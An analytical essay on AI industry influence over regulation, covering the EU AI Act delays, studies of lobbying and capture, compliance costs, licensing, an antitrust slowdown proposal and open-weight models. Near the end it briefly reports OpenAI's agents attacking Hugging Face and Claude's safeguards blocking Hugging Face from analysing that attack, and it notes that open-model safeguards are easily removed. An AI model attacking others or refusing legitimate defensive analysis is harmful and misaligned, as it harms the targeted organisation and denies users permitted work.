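The Commission can therefore fine the developer of a frontier model today, while an employer whose software rejects applicants unfairly has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements. (Whether frontier rules cause such gaps is the displacement question.)

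The Commission gave practical reasons for the difference. Companies were waiting for technical standards on how to meet the high-risk requirements, and the standards bodies were late. Several countries had also been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the rules. Model developers already had the Code, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them directly. The Commission also wanted to reduce the cost of complying with EU digital law in general.

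Lobbying probably helped cause the delay. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, although these figures cover every digital law. Lobbying explains much less convincingly why the delay covered high-risk uses and left models out. The companies had asked for a pause in enforcing the whole Act, and given the choice, the leading developers would presumably have postponed the rules that applied to them. The delay mainly benefited the banks, employers, manufacturers and software firms that sell or use high-risk systems. These include Google and Microsoft, but also thousands of companies that have never trained a model.

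The delay in the standards may also be partly due to industry, because company employees and consultants do much of the work in the standards bodies. An anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that the process was "so captured" that the standards would not reflect the spirit of the Act. This is one person's opinion about the standards' content, and it is not evidence that anyone deliberately delayed them.

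The Commission's proposal fit its stated reasons better than the final law does. It would have applied the high-risk rules some months after the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed so that companies could plan, and employers and banks will have the extra time even if the standards arrive early.

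## What do systematic studies of industry influence find?

The letters, drafts and minutes behind the state laws and the EU's AI Act show what certain companies wanted from certain bills. But accounts based on these records depend on which episodes the writer chooses, so a few researchers have tried more systematic methods. They have interviewed experts, coded news reports and counted the sources that companies cite in comments to regulators. Most of the influence they recorded pushed towards weaker rules or none. This supports critics who suspect corrosive capture, but it offers little support to those who think industry produced the focus on frontier models.

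### Interviews with policy experts

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews online in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with experts at European think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer asked which companies were trying to influence policy and what they wanted, then showed each expert a list of mechanisms and asked which mattered most.

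| Mechanism | Interviews that named it | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies tell officials that regulation would cost the United States an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university laboratories and research centres |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
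| Status | 7 | Politicians want to be seen with a fashionable chief executive |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles |

These figures show how many experts thought a mechanism was important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it. Some answers are also out of date. Only four interviewees named donations and gifts, but the interviews took place 18 months before the Leading the Future network began raising money for the midterms.

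The fifteen mentions of agenda-setting are too varied to be strong support for the view that companies steered lawmakers towards frontier models. Some interviewees meant arguments against any regulation, such as the race with China or the claim that safety and innovation conflict. Others meant that companies draw officials into technical detail, where the companies know more. One AI ethics researcher complained that attention to text and image generators lets police, military and surveillance uses go unnoticed. This comes closest to the displacement claim, but the researcher was contrasting chatbots with surveillance, not future catastrophes with present harms.

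Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, although many worried about how much influence companies had. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One thought AI developers had no market position to protect because their products were not yet commercially successful. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

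The first of these reasons is weaker now, because by June 2026 Anthropic was proposing rules for developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue, which implies that some developers earn that much. A former congressional staffer also told Wei and colleagues that a large company might ask lawmakers to write its existing practices into law, to its competitors' disadvantage.

Wei and colleagues did not choose their seventeen interviewees at random, and found some through people they knew, so the interviews can show a range of opinion but not how common each opinion is among experts. They also asked only about harmful influence, so the interviews cannot show how often companies gave officials good advice. Excluding company employees made the answers more independent, but it also removed the people who knew best what the companies had asked for in private.

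### A count of news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, took their evidence from the news. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms and looked for them in 100 articles. The mechanisms fall into five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and private meetings;
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who own shares in a company they regulate;
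- market influence, such as a dominant company dictating technical standards;
- elusion of law, such as disregarding or misinterpreting privacy and copyright law;
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or playing down risks.

They recorded 249 instances, most often of influence on public debate and elusion of law.

The total combines two very different samples. The first came from seven experts who met weekly for more than ten months to discuss regulatory capture, using articles from their own reading. Birhane and colleagues drew 25 articles at random from 100 that the experts had collected. All 25 contained at least one mechanism, which is unsurprising because the experts were collecting articles about capture. This sample can show whether the list of mechanisms covers the cases the experts already had in mind, but not how common those cases are.

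For the other 75 articles, Birhane and colleagues searched Google News around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They kept only reports from Reuters, because an earlier comparison of news sites had rated it the most reliable. Annotators found at least one mechanism in 64 of these. They found lobbying in 10 of the experts' 25 articles but in 2 of the 75 from Reuters, and officials moving to or from industry in 6 of the 25 but 4 of the 75. The Reuters figures are probably low because few private meetings make a news agency's daily coverage.

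The search also missed much of the history of frontier regulation. It covered three periods between October 2023 and March 2025 but skipped July to December 2024, when SB 1047 was amended and vetoed. Headlines had to contain one of 17 terms. These included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and five other names, but not Anthropic, which had won changes to SB 1047.

Two members of the team read each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one but not all for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. In one case, an annotator had classed a partnership between Mistral and the German defence start-up Helsing as economic coercion of the government. The team removed the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat.

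Even careful readers will rarely produce identical lists when there are 27 mechanisms to choose from and often several in one article. But if two people who helped develop the categories list no mechanisms in common in a third of cases, another team could easily arrive at a total well above or below 249.

An "instance" also differs from a case of capture as Wei and colleagues define it. A company that trains a model on copyrighted books without permission may have broken the law without changing it. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not try to measure the extent of capture, but they are less cautious in their conclusion, where they describe the findings as evidence of the "breadth and depth" of capture and urge policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency.

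The arguments they collected are better evidence of what companies want. Annotators found arguments that could justify capture in 49 of the 100 articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15), then appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness. Almost all of the 11 recurring arguments are reasons to regulate less, later or not at all, and none is a warning of catastrophe.

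The absence of such warnings is weak evidence against the origin claim, because annotators were looking for arguments that excuse weak oversight. They wrote these arguments down in their own words, so they could have recorded warnings too, and the first search period included the Bletchley summit, when warnings were frequent. But the list of mechanisms has an entry for playing down risks and none for exaggerating them or for seeking strict rules to burden a rival. An executive who frightened senators to win a licensing scheme might have gone unrecorded, or appeared only under a general heading such as lobbying.

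### Evidence in comments to federal agencies

US agencies generally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule. Companies can respond with so much technical material that only well-funded participants can produce or keep up with it, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture. If companies did this on AI policy, their comments should contain more evidence than anyone else's.

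Tran and colleagues tested the idea on 40 dockets about AI from ten federal agencies. They started with 13,698 comments and removed duplicates, mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to find every source the comments cited. Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers compared commenters at equal comment length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of the same length (95% confidence interval) | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
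|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 (0.48 to 0.79) | 2.5 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 (1.33 to 2.08) | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 (1.29 to 3.59) | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 (1.83 to 2.95) | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 (1.74 to 3.32) | 9.6 |

The last column shows the business figure multiplied by each ratio. Only individuals cited sources less often than businesses did. The gap was widest for research articles. Universities cited them about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society groups cited them more than three times as often. Businesses relied mainly on websites, a category that ranges from technical reports to company blogs.

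Businesses submitted 709 comments, more than any other group, but seem to have cited fewer works in total than civil society groups or universities. The figures on self-citation cover 748 works cited in business comments, compared with 1,302 for civil society groups and 1,146 for universities. Businesses did not stand out for citing themselves either. Of the 38 organisations that made 55 per cent of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups, 10 were companies and 9 were universities.

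These results are evidence against information capture through comments alone. They are weaker evidence against capture by industry as a whole, because trade associations also speak for companies. The associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and did not differ significantly from universities or civil society groups in total citations. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the documented arguments to their associations.

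Citations are also a poor measure of the knowledge that gives AI developers their advantage. A developer can describe unpublished tests of its own model without citing anything, and the agency may have no way to check the description. If a company pays for a university study and the university cites it, a count of citations by commenter records the study as university evidence. This kind of influence on academics came up in ten of the interviews by Wei and colleagues.

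Companies may cite less evidence in public comments and still have strong influence, because the dockets do not record their private conversations with officials. A company that has already persuaded an official in private has little reason to submit a well-sourced comment. Tran and colleagues also had no measure of outcomes, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. They review earlier research by Susan Webb Yackee and others, which found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules in other fields.

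The study is also limited as evidence about frontier regulation because it covers only federal agencies, while the laws in California, New York and Illinois came from state legislatures. At most, it shows how companies behave in one formal procedure that none of the enacted American frontier laws went through.

### Hearing witnesses and the AI Action Plan

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, starting with the one where Altman asked for licences. She classified the witnesses by background and grouped passages of their testimony by theme.

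Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants (63 per cent) represented industry, but elsewhere she says that 21 people testified, which would make the share 48 per cent. She classes eight witnesses purely as industry, including three heads of start-ups who spoke about election deepfakes. She labels Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, prominent advocates of stricter oversight, as both academic and industry. Industry was well represented, but whether its presence was overwhelming, as she says, depends on how one counts people like these.

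She found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in accordance with American values. In her best example, Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped to help cure cancer one day but that its current systems could not. At the second hearing, Senator Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that limitation.

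Other examples do not show that senators learned these ideas from companies. Leach pairs a remark by NVIDIA's William Dally that the AI genie was already out of the bottle with Senator Booker's use of the same metaphor, but Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Politicians have long spoken of technology as progress and of China as a rival, so a senator and a witness may agree only because both had heard the same phrases.

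The three ideas mostly favour light regulation of any kind, but one remark by Altman is relevant to the frontier focus. He asked that no new law stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. A legislator who followed this advice would write rules for the largest developers. Leach treats the remark as rhetoric that serves big companies, but such rules would burden OpenAI and spare its smaller competitors.

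Two studies compare what people told the Trump administration with its AI Action Plan, a national strategy published in July 2025. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the plan and letters from the public consultation using topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effect on people's lives, while other groups concentrated on developing the technology. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development.

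Shared topics are weak evidence of influence. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, a month before the consultation opened, so his administration had already chosen a direction that many companies liked.

Matching specific proposals is more convincing. In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student research paper, Dinesh tried to do this for seven large companies.

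| Subject | What companies asked for | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Meta: a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act; OpenAI: exclusions from environmental review | Both, with the permit as something to explore |
| Open-weight models | Meta: federal support | Support for open models |
| State laws | Amazon and Google: federal preemption; OpenAI: preemption of frontier security rules like SB 1047 | Less federal funding for states with "burdensome" AI rules |
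| Evaluation of models | Amazon and Anthropic: stronger federal capacity to test models for national security | Federal guidelines and research on evaluation |
| Export controls on chips | Google, OpenAI and Meta: looser controls or exemptions | Stricter enforcement |

The permit is the strongest match, because two parties are unlikely to arrive independently at the same provision of the same statute. Dinesh goes too far when he says the other matches can't be coincidence because agencies must consider relevant comments. That duty applies to binding rules, and the plan is a statement of policy. Even where the duty applies, an agency may consider a comment and reject it. He also compared the plan only with company submissions, so other groups may have requested the same things. The export controls show that the companies could lose when the administration put national security first.

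The request for federal testing is the part of the plan most relevant to frontier models. Amazon and Anthropic wanted the government to become better at evaluating powerful systems. Under the plan, the government would do this, but developers would not have to submit to evaluation. Companies can therefore draw officials' attention to frontier risks while the resulting policy places very little burden on them.

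### Counts of lobbyists

Lobbying disclosures cover far more activity than any hearing or consultation. *Generative Influence*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that the number of federal lobbyists working on AI rose by 168 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,570, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists. They represented 774 organisations, according to an OpenSecrets analysis in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) estimates that Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work that year.

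Few of these lobbyists work for companies that train frontier models. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* reports that software and services companies accounted for 30 per cent of them. The rest worked for organisations in fields such as health care, finance, media, manufacturing and defence. The count also includes lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles. Each lobbyist counts equally, whether they raised AI once in 2025 for a hospital group or worked for OpenAI all year.

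Public Citizen concludes that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. Lobbyist counts alone cannot support this, because they combine both sides of each dispute and would have risen anyway once members of Congress began writing AI bills. The subject of the lobbying is a better clue. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) names federal preemption of state AI rules as a dominant topic in 2025. Some of that lobbying, including Anthropic's, opposed preemption, but Amazon, Google and OpenAI had all asked for it in their comments on the Action Plan.

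Dinesh looked at eight companies individually. Of the 401 bills and resolutions on which they reported lobbying in 2024, 84 had titles that mentioned AI, algorithms or deepfakes. Microsoft lobbied on 30 of these, Google on 22, Meta on 11, OpenAI on 9 and Anthropic on 4. (These figures count a bill again for each company that lobbied on it, and leave out any bill that regulates AI without saying so in its title.)

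The same data show that the companies most closely associated with frontier rules were relatively small lobbyists. Between 2020 and mid-2025, Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft together spent about $278 million on federal lobbying on all subjects, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent $4 million. OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying has grown quickly since then, and their spending reached new highs in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). But none of the four larger companies led the campaign for frontier rules, despite having far more money, which suggests that money did not decide what lawmakers regulated.

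### Rules on uses or rules on models

Three of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed (an academic, a policy analyst and a think tank executive) said that companies had pushed for rules on individual uses of AI and against direct regulation of general-purpose systems. The executive added that companies had tried to shift duties from model developers to the businesses that deploy the models. Another interviewee, a congressional staffer, said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

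These accounts match what Google and Microsoft asked for in Brussels in 2022 and what IBM asked of the Senate in 2023. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry as a whole produced the focus on frontier models. A frontier law singles out model developers, whom a use-based law would largely leave alone. However, three interviews are weak support for a general claim, and they do not rule out a campaign by a few companies, such as OpenAI's campaign for licences.

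Corrosive capture fits this evidence much better. Companies argued that regulation would harm innovation, sought preemption of state laws and tried to shift duties onto their customers. All of these would weaken or prevent regulation of developers. The evidence that companies applied this pressure is stronger than the evidence that it worked, since most of the experts interviewed in 2024 did not think that policy had yet been captured.

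One of their worries does concern frontier laws directly. A think tank executive told Wei and colleagues that companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect set "the agenda for regulation". The executive correctly anticipated the form of California's law. However, Anthropic's policy came after the White House commitments of July 2023, so it can help explain what frontier laws require, but not why officials had already begun to single out frontier models.

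None of these studies compares companies' requests for stricter and weaker rules with successive drafts of a frontier AI bill. The best evidence about such bills still comes from individual cases like SB 1047.

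## Would frontier rules shield leading companies from competitors?

A rule can protect a leading company even if the company never asked for it. If compliance costs every developer about the same, the largest can easily afford it, while a smaller rival may have to drop out. To judge whether a rule shields leading companies from competitors, we therefore need to know what it costs, who pays, and whether a newcomer can still release a model.

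### Who makes the charge, and what they stand to gain

In the summer of 2023, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, accused executives of wanting AI rules that would keep new competitors out. According to Fortune (2023), he compared them to the bootleggers in the story of the Baptists and the bootleggers.

Two well-known researchers agreed with him that autumn. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* reports that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". In a post quoted by Futurism, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

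In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, according to Crypto News Navigator. His reply addresses start-ups that pay to use Claude, whose growth benefits Anthropic, but not those that compete with it by training their own models.

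Sacks went further in September 2026, after Amodei and Altman had called for slower progress. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he said OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. He told them to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended to "form a cartel". He also objected to an approval process that would replace product liability, and to evaluators policing competitors "who aren't even at the frontier".

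Most of these accusers have money or careers at stake too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, two of its staff, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), argue that start-ups and researchers will increasingly build on open-source models because they are cheap and easy to modify. Ng runs a fund that creates AI companies, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* notes that LeCun's employer had built its strategy on open models.

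Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, said in September 2026 that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing was "very dangerous" and could produce an oligopoly with control over policy. His own interests are mixed. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* points out that he is an investor in Anthropic, so he would profit if the rules kept rivals out. But he also runs a venture firm with many other investments, and AllMind AI's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* lists him among the backers of Leading the Future, the political fund that opposed the legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act.

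OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the same fund. If OpenAI's leaders had seen the RAISE Act as protection from competitors, he would have had little reason to pay for a campaign against its sponsor. He may have thought the original bill's ban on releasing dangerous models would hurt OpenAI more than the bill would help it.

In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf sets out common signs and causes of capture, looks for them in the AI industry, and concludes that the danger is serious. His analysis gives lawmakers good reason to be careful, but it does not show that any particular rule has shut out a competitor. Showing that would require looking at the rule's cost and coverage.

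### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Much of the cost of complying with a frontier law is fixed, meaning that it does not grow with a company's sales. A developer has to write a safety framework, train staff to recognise incidents and hire lawyers to check the reports, whether it has a million users or a billion.

The invented figures below illustrate the effect under a law that costs every covered company $10 million a year and exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

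| Annual revenue | Annual cost of compliance | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | Nothing | 0% |
| $501 million | $10 million | 2.0% |
| $600 million | $10 million | 1.7% |
| $65 billion | $10 million | 0.015% |

Relative to revenue, the burden on the company with $600 million is about 108 times as heavy as the burden on the company with $65 billion, and the exempt company has none. A law like this could therefore favor the largest developer over medium-sized rivals, and small developers over both. It also gives a company earning $499 million a reason to delay further sales, although a $10 million cost is unlikely to hold back a fast-growing business.

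Lawmakers often use exemptions to avoid burdening small firms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a federal labour law that spares businesses with revenue below $500,000 from certain record-keeping. But the state frontier laws exempt small firms from only some requirements. In California, any frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, according to National Law Review. This rule applies even to a company with no revenue if it trains a large enough model.

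Differing state laws add to the cost of compliance. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days, and that New York also requires developers to register. New York's regulators can write further rules, so the cost of complying with its law may change without new legislation.

### What compliance is likely to cost

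Published estimates of compliance costs under frontier laws are scarce and weak. Will Rinehart of AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, asked several language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate the hours a developer would need to comply. He argues that official projections of compliance costs tend to be too low, but in an earlier piece for AEI, he called such estimates "notoriously unreliable". Language models' guesses also don't become evidence just because several models make similar ones.

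*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a model-generated document marked as unverified, estimates that compliance would take 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost $420,000 to $560,000, or less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $600 million. The true cost could be several times higher without making the law a serious barrier to such a company.

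The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections. The EU's Code of Practice says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The same article cites an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that bringing a high-risk system into compliance costs about $600,000, then $100,000 a year.

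Critics of the EU AI Act sometimes cite larger percentages. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17 per cent of development costs. If both figures described the same system, it would have cost about €2.4 million to develop, far less than a frontier model. Neither these figures nor the German one measures the cost of complying with the frontier tier.

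That tier may be expensive even for established companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the Code's safety chapter goes well beyond what the industry was already doing. If so, the leading companies have less of an advantage than they would under a rule based on their existing practices.

Outside evaluation could also cost much more than writing reports. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That averages $200 million a year, which is a third of revenue for a company earning $600 million and about 0.3 per cent for one earning $65 billion. A smaller developer would presumably need a smaller contract, so this is not an estimate of what an audit law would cost it. But it suggests that requiring permanent evaluators inside every company would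 be much harder on small developers than requiring an annual audit.

Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist at Townhall, argues for liability instead. He reasons that an audit costs a start-up as much as it costs a large company, while damages rise with the harm a product does. Erickson says that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote almost the whole column. Dickinson likewise prefers general laws on harm and fraud to rules written for one technology. But defending a lawsuit also has a large fixed cost, and a start-up that causes a billion dollars of damage will go bankrupt long before it pays. Liability would burden small developers less than audits do, partly because they often couldn't pay the damages.

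### From publishing to asking permission

The rules called frontier regulation affect market entry in very different ways. The table is based on the assumption that lawmakers exempt small developers from each rule wherever possible.

| Instrument | Main effect on a challenger | Does the exemption remove it? | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing frameworks and reporting incidents | Staff time and legal fees | Mostly | Law in California, New York and Illinois |
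| Independent audits | Auditors' fees and staff time | Yes, until the company grows | Law in Illinois, with audits from 2028 |
| Licence before release | Delay, and the risk of refusal | Only while its models are behind the frontier | Proposed |
| Limits on the pace of development | It may be unable to overtake the leaders | Only while its models are behind the frontier | Proposed |
| Antitrust exemption for coordination | Leaders may compete less with one another | No | Anthropic asked for a narrow one in September 2026 |

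Publication and audit requirements cost money but do not prevent anyone from releasing a model. An exempt start-up pays little or nothing, and by the time it loses the exemption, it has revenue to cover the cost. This largely answers the charge that current state laws shield leading companies from competitors, although medium-sized companies still have a reasonable complaint.

A licence is different because a company has to wait for a decision. Suppose a start-up spends $50 million a month and has no product on sale. A six-month wait would cost it $300 million, which its investors might not be willing to pay. An established company would also have to wait to release its new model, but it could keep selling the old one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that leading laboratories also have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification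 process.

Lawmakers cannot easily solve this by exempting small companies. A licence is meant to stop dangerous models before release, and a developer's low revenue does not make its model safer. If the exemption covers only weak models, a start-up loses it as soon as it builds something good enough to compete with the leaders. An exemption that also covered powerful models would allow small companies to release dangerous ones without a licence.

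US airline regulation gives reason to worry that frontier rules would shield leading companies. Erickson points out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly between US states, never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. Sacks fears that federal testing of AI would produce a long queue, like those at the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling such testing a "DMV for AI" and predicting that it would become "pure regulatory capture".

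The effect on competitors would depend partly on whether developers needed permission to release a model. The federal FRONTIER Act would not require permission, but would let the government suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials were slow or short of staff, the model would stay on sale, whereas under a licensing system the delay would keep it off the market. Amodei wants officials to be able to block unacceptable models after mandatory tests, which is closer to licensing. The effect of that approach on competitors would depend on deadlines, appeals and whether a developer could release a model if the testers missed the deadline.

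### Slowing down together

Limits on the pace of development could help either the leaders or their rivals, depending on which companies they cover. Erickson puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If OpenAI and Anthropic alone stopped for four months, Meta could catch up. If a law also stopped Meta whenever it reached the frontier, Meta could match the leaders but never pass them.

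The leading companies would also save money. The American Conservative argues that OpenAI and Anthropic spend so heavily because each fears the other will overtake it, and that a joint slowdown would let both spend less without that fear. They would save this money even if they sincerely believed their models were dangerous.

Sacks answers that the companies need no law to slow down, since either can do so on its own. He adds that they already have business reasons to, because they could face huge claims for damages after a serious cyberattack and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to the other, so both might prefer a slower race and still be unwilling to go first. Agreeing to slow down together would solve that problem, but section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements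 between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

For this reason, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let the companies discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Six days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and they seek an injunction and triple damages.

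*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs built their case from public statements. Amodei had written that some conversations would need a waiver, Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane had confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's statement as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. They offer no internal documents, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The court would still have to find that the companies agreed to delay products, not just that they worked together on safety.

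Exempting small developers would not address this problem, because an antitrust waiver places no duty on them. The American Conservative compares the proposal to a Depression-era plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric. Swope designed his plan for firms with at least 50 employees, but it was still a plan for a cartel, with trade associations meant to keep prices high.

A cartel usually helps the competitors outside it. If the leading companies released weaker models than they could, smaller developers could match them more easily. Customers would be the most likely to lose, because they would wait longer for better products or pay more for existing ones. An antitrust waiver would therefore shield the leaders mainly from one another, unless the government also held everyone else to the pace they agreed on.

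The scope of the waiver matters because companies can tell each other about a newly discovered way to disable a model's safeguards without agreeing on release dates or prices. Even so, Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that companies sharing safety information directly may break antitrust law, and suggests that the government or a private body pass it between them. This would provide much of the safety benefit with less risk of collusion. It would not help companies that want to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI, which is the request hardest to separate from their commercial interests.

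### Open-weight developers

However much they spend, developers who publish their models' parameters cannot control what other people do with copies of the model. Some common safety duties are written as if developers had that control.

| Duty | Can an open-weight developer meet it? |
|---|---|
| Test the model and publish the results | Yes, before release |
| Report serious incidents | Only those it learns about |
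| Watch for dangerous requests | Usually not, when the model runs on other people's computers |
| Keep safeguards in place | No, because users can remove them |
| Withdraw the model from use | No, because copies remain |

Ball makes the point about monitoring and safeguards, and adds that removing safeguards often takes very little computing power. An approval process would therefore treat open models more harshly even if its rules never mentioned them. A tester could approve a closed model because it refuses to help with a biological weapon, then reject the same model in open form because anyone could remove the refusals. This would hurt open-weight developers, but it would not by itself show that the rule was written to protect their competitors, since open models might really be more dangerous.

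The enacted American laws mostly avoid the problem. According to National Law Review's summary, California requires large developers to describe how they secure *unreleased* model weights, so publishing the weights later does not break that duty. The revenue test also exempts many open-weight developers from the heavier duties, because a company that gives its models away may earn little from them. Meta is not exempt, because its advertising revenue counts.

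The AI Alliance campaigned against the RAISE Act, claiming that it would "threaten open source". The claim was more plausible before the governor's amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, because a developer who could not guarantee its safeguards would have struggled to comply with the ban.

European law gives open-weight developers less protection at the frontier. They lose their exemption from the transparency duties if their model poses a systemic risk, as the think tank interface explains, and must then also meet the heavier safety duties. Some of these safety duties are easier to meet than they look. For example, the deadlines for reporting the most serious kinds of incident range from two to ten days, but they begin when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a developer does not miss them merely because it cannot see what users do.

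Sacks has also accused Anthropic of trying to weaken open models by other means. In July 2026 he said that labelling Chinese open-weight models as the product of stolen intellectual property would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his examples, the American start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor, which had both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Such a label would raise costs for companies that never train a frontier model. But it would be a trade or intellectual property measure, and none of the state frontier laws contains it.

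Restricting open models could also harm safety. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Claude's safeguards blocked Hugging Face from using it to analyse the attack, according to The American Conservative. Hugging Face used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. In 2025, Ball thought that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the additional risks, but that this could change as models improved.

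### If training already costs a billion dollars

The simplest objection to the competition claim is that hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier model anyway. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI research finding that the cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Another estimate puts the growth at 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a rate at which the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Hardware accounts for half to two-thirds of development costs, and research staff for much of the rest.

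Spending $10 million on compliance would add 1 per cent to the cost of a billion-dollar training run. An investor willing to fund the run would not refuse to fund compliance. This is a convincing reason to doubt that publication duties and ordinary audits would shield leading companies from competitors.

The argument is much less convincing for licences. A newcomer that has raised several billion dollars can pay for compliance, but it may not survive if its licence is long delayed or refused after it has spent the money. The harder it is to finance training, the more investors will care whether the finished model can be sold.

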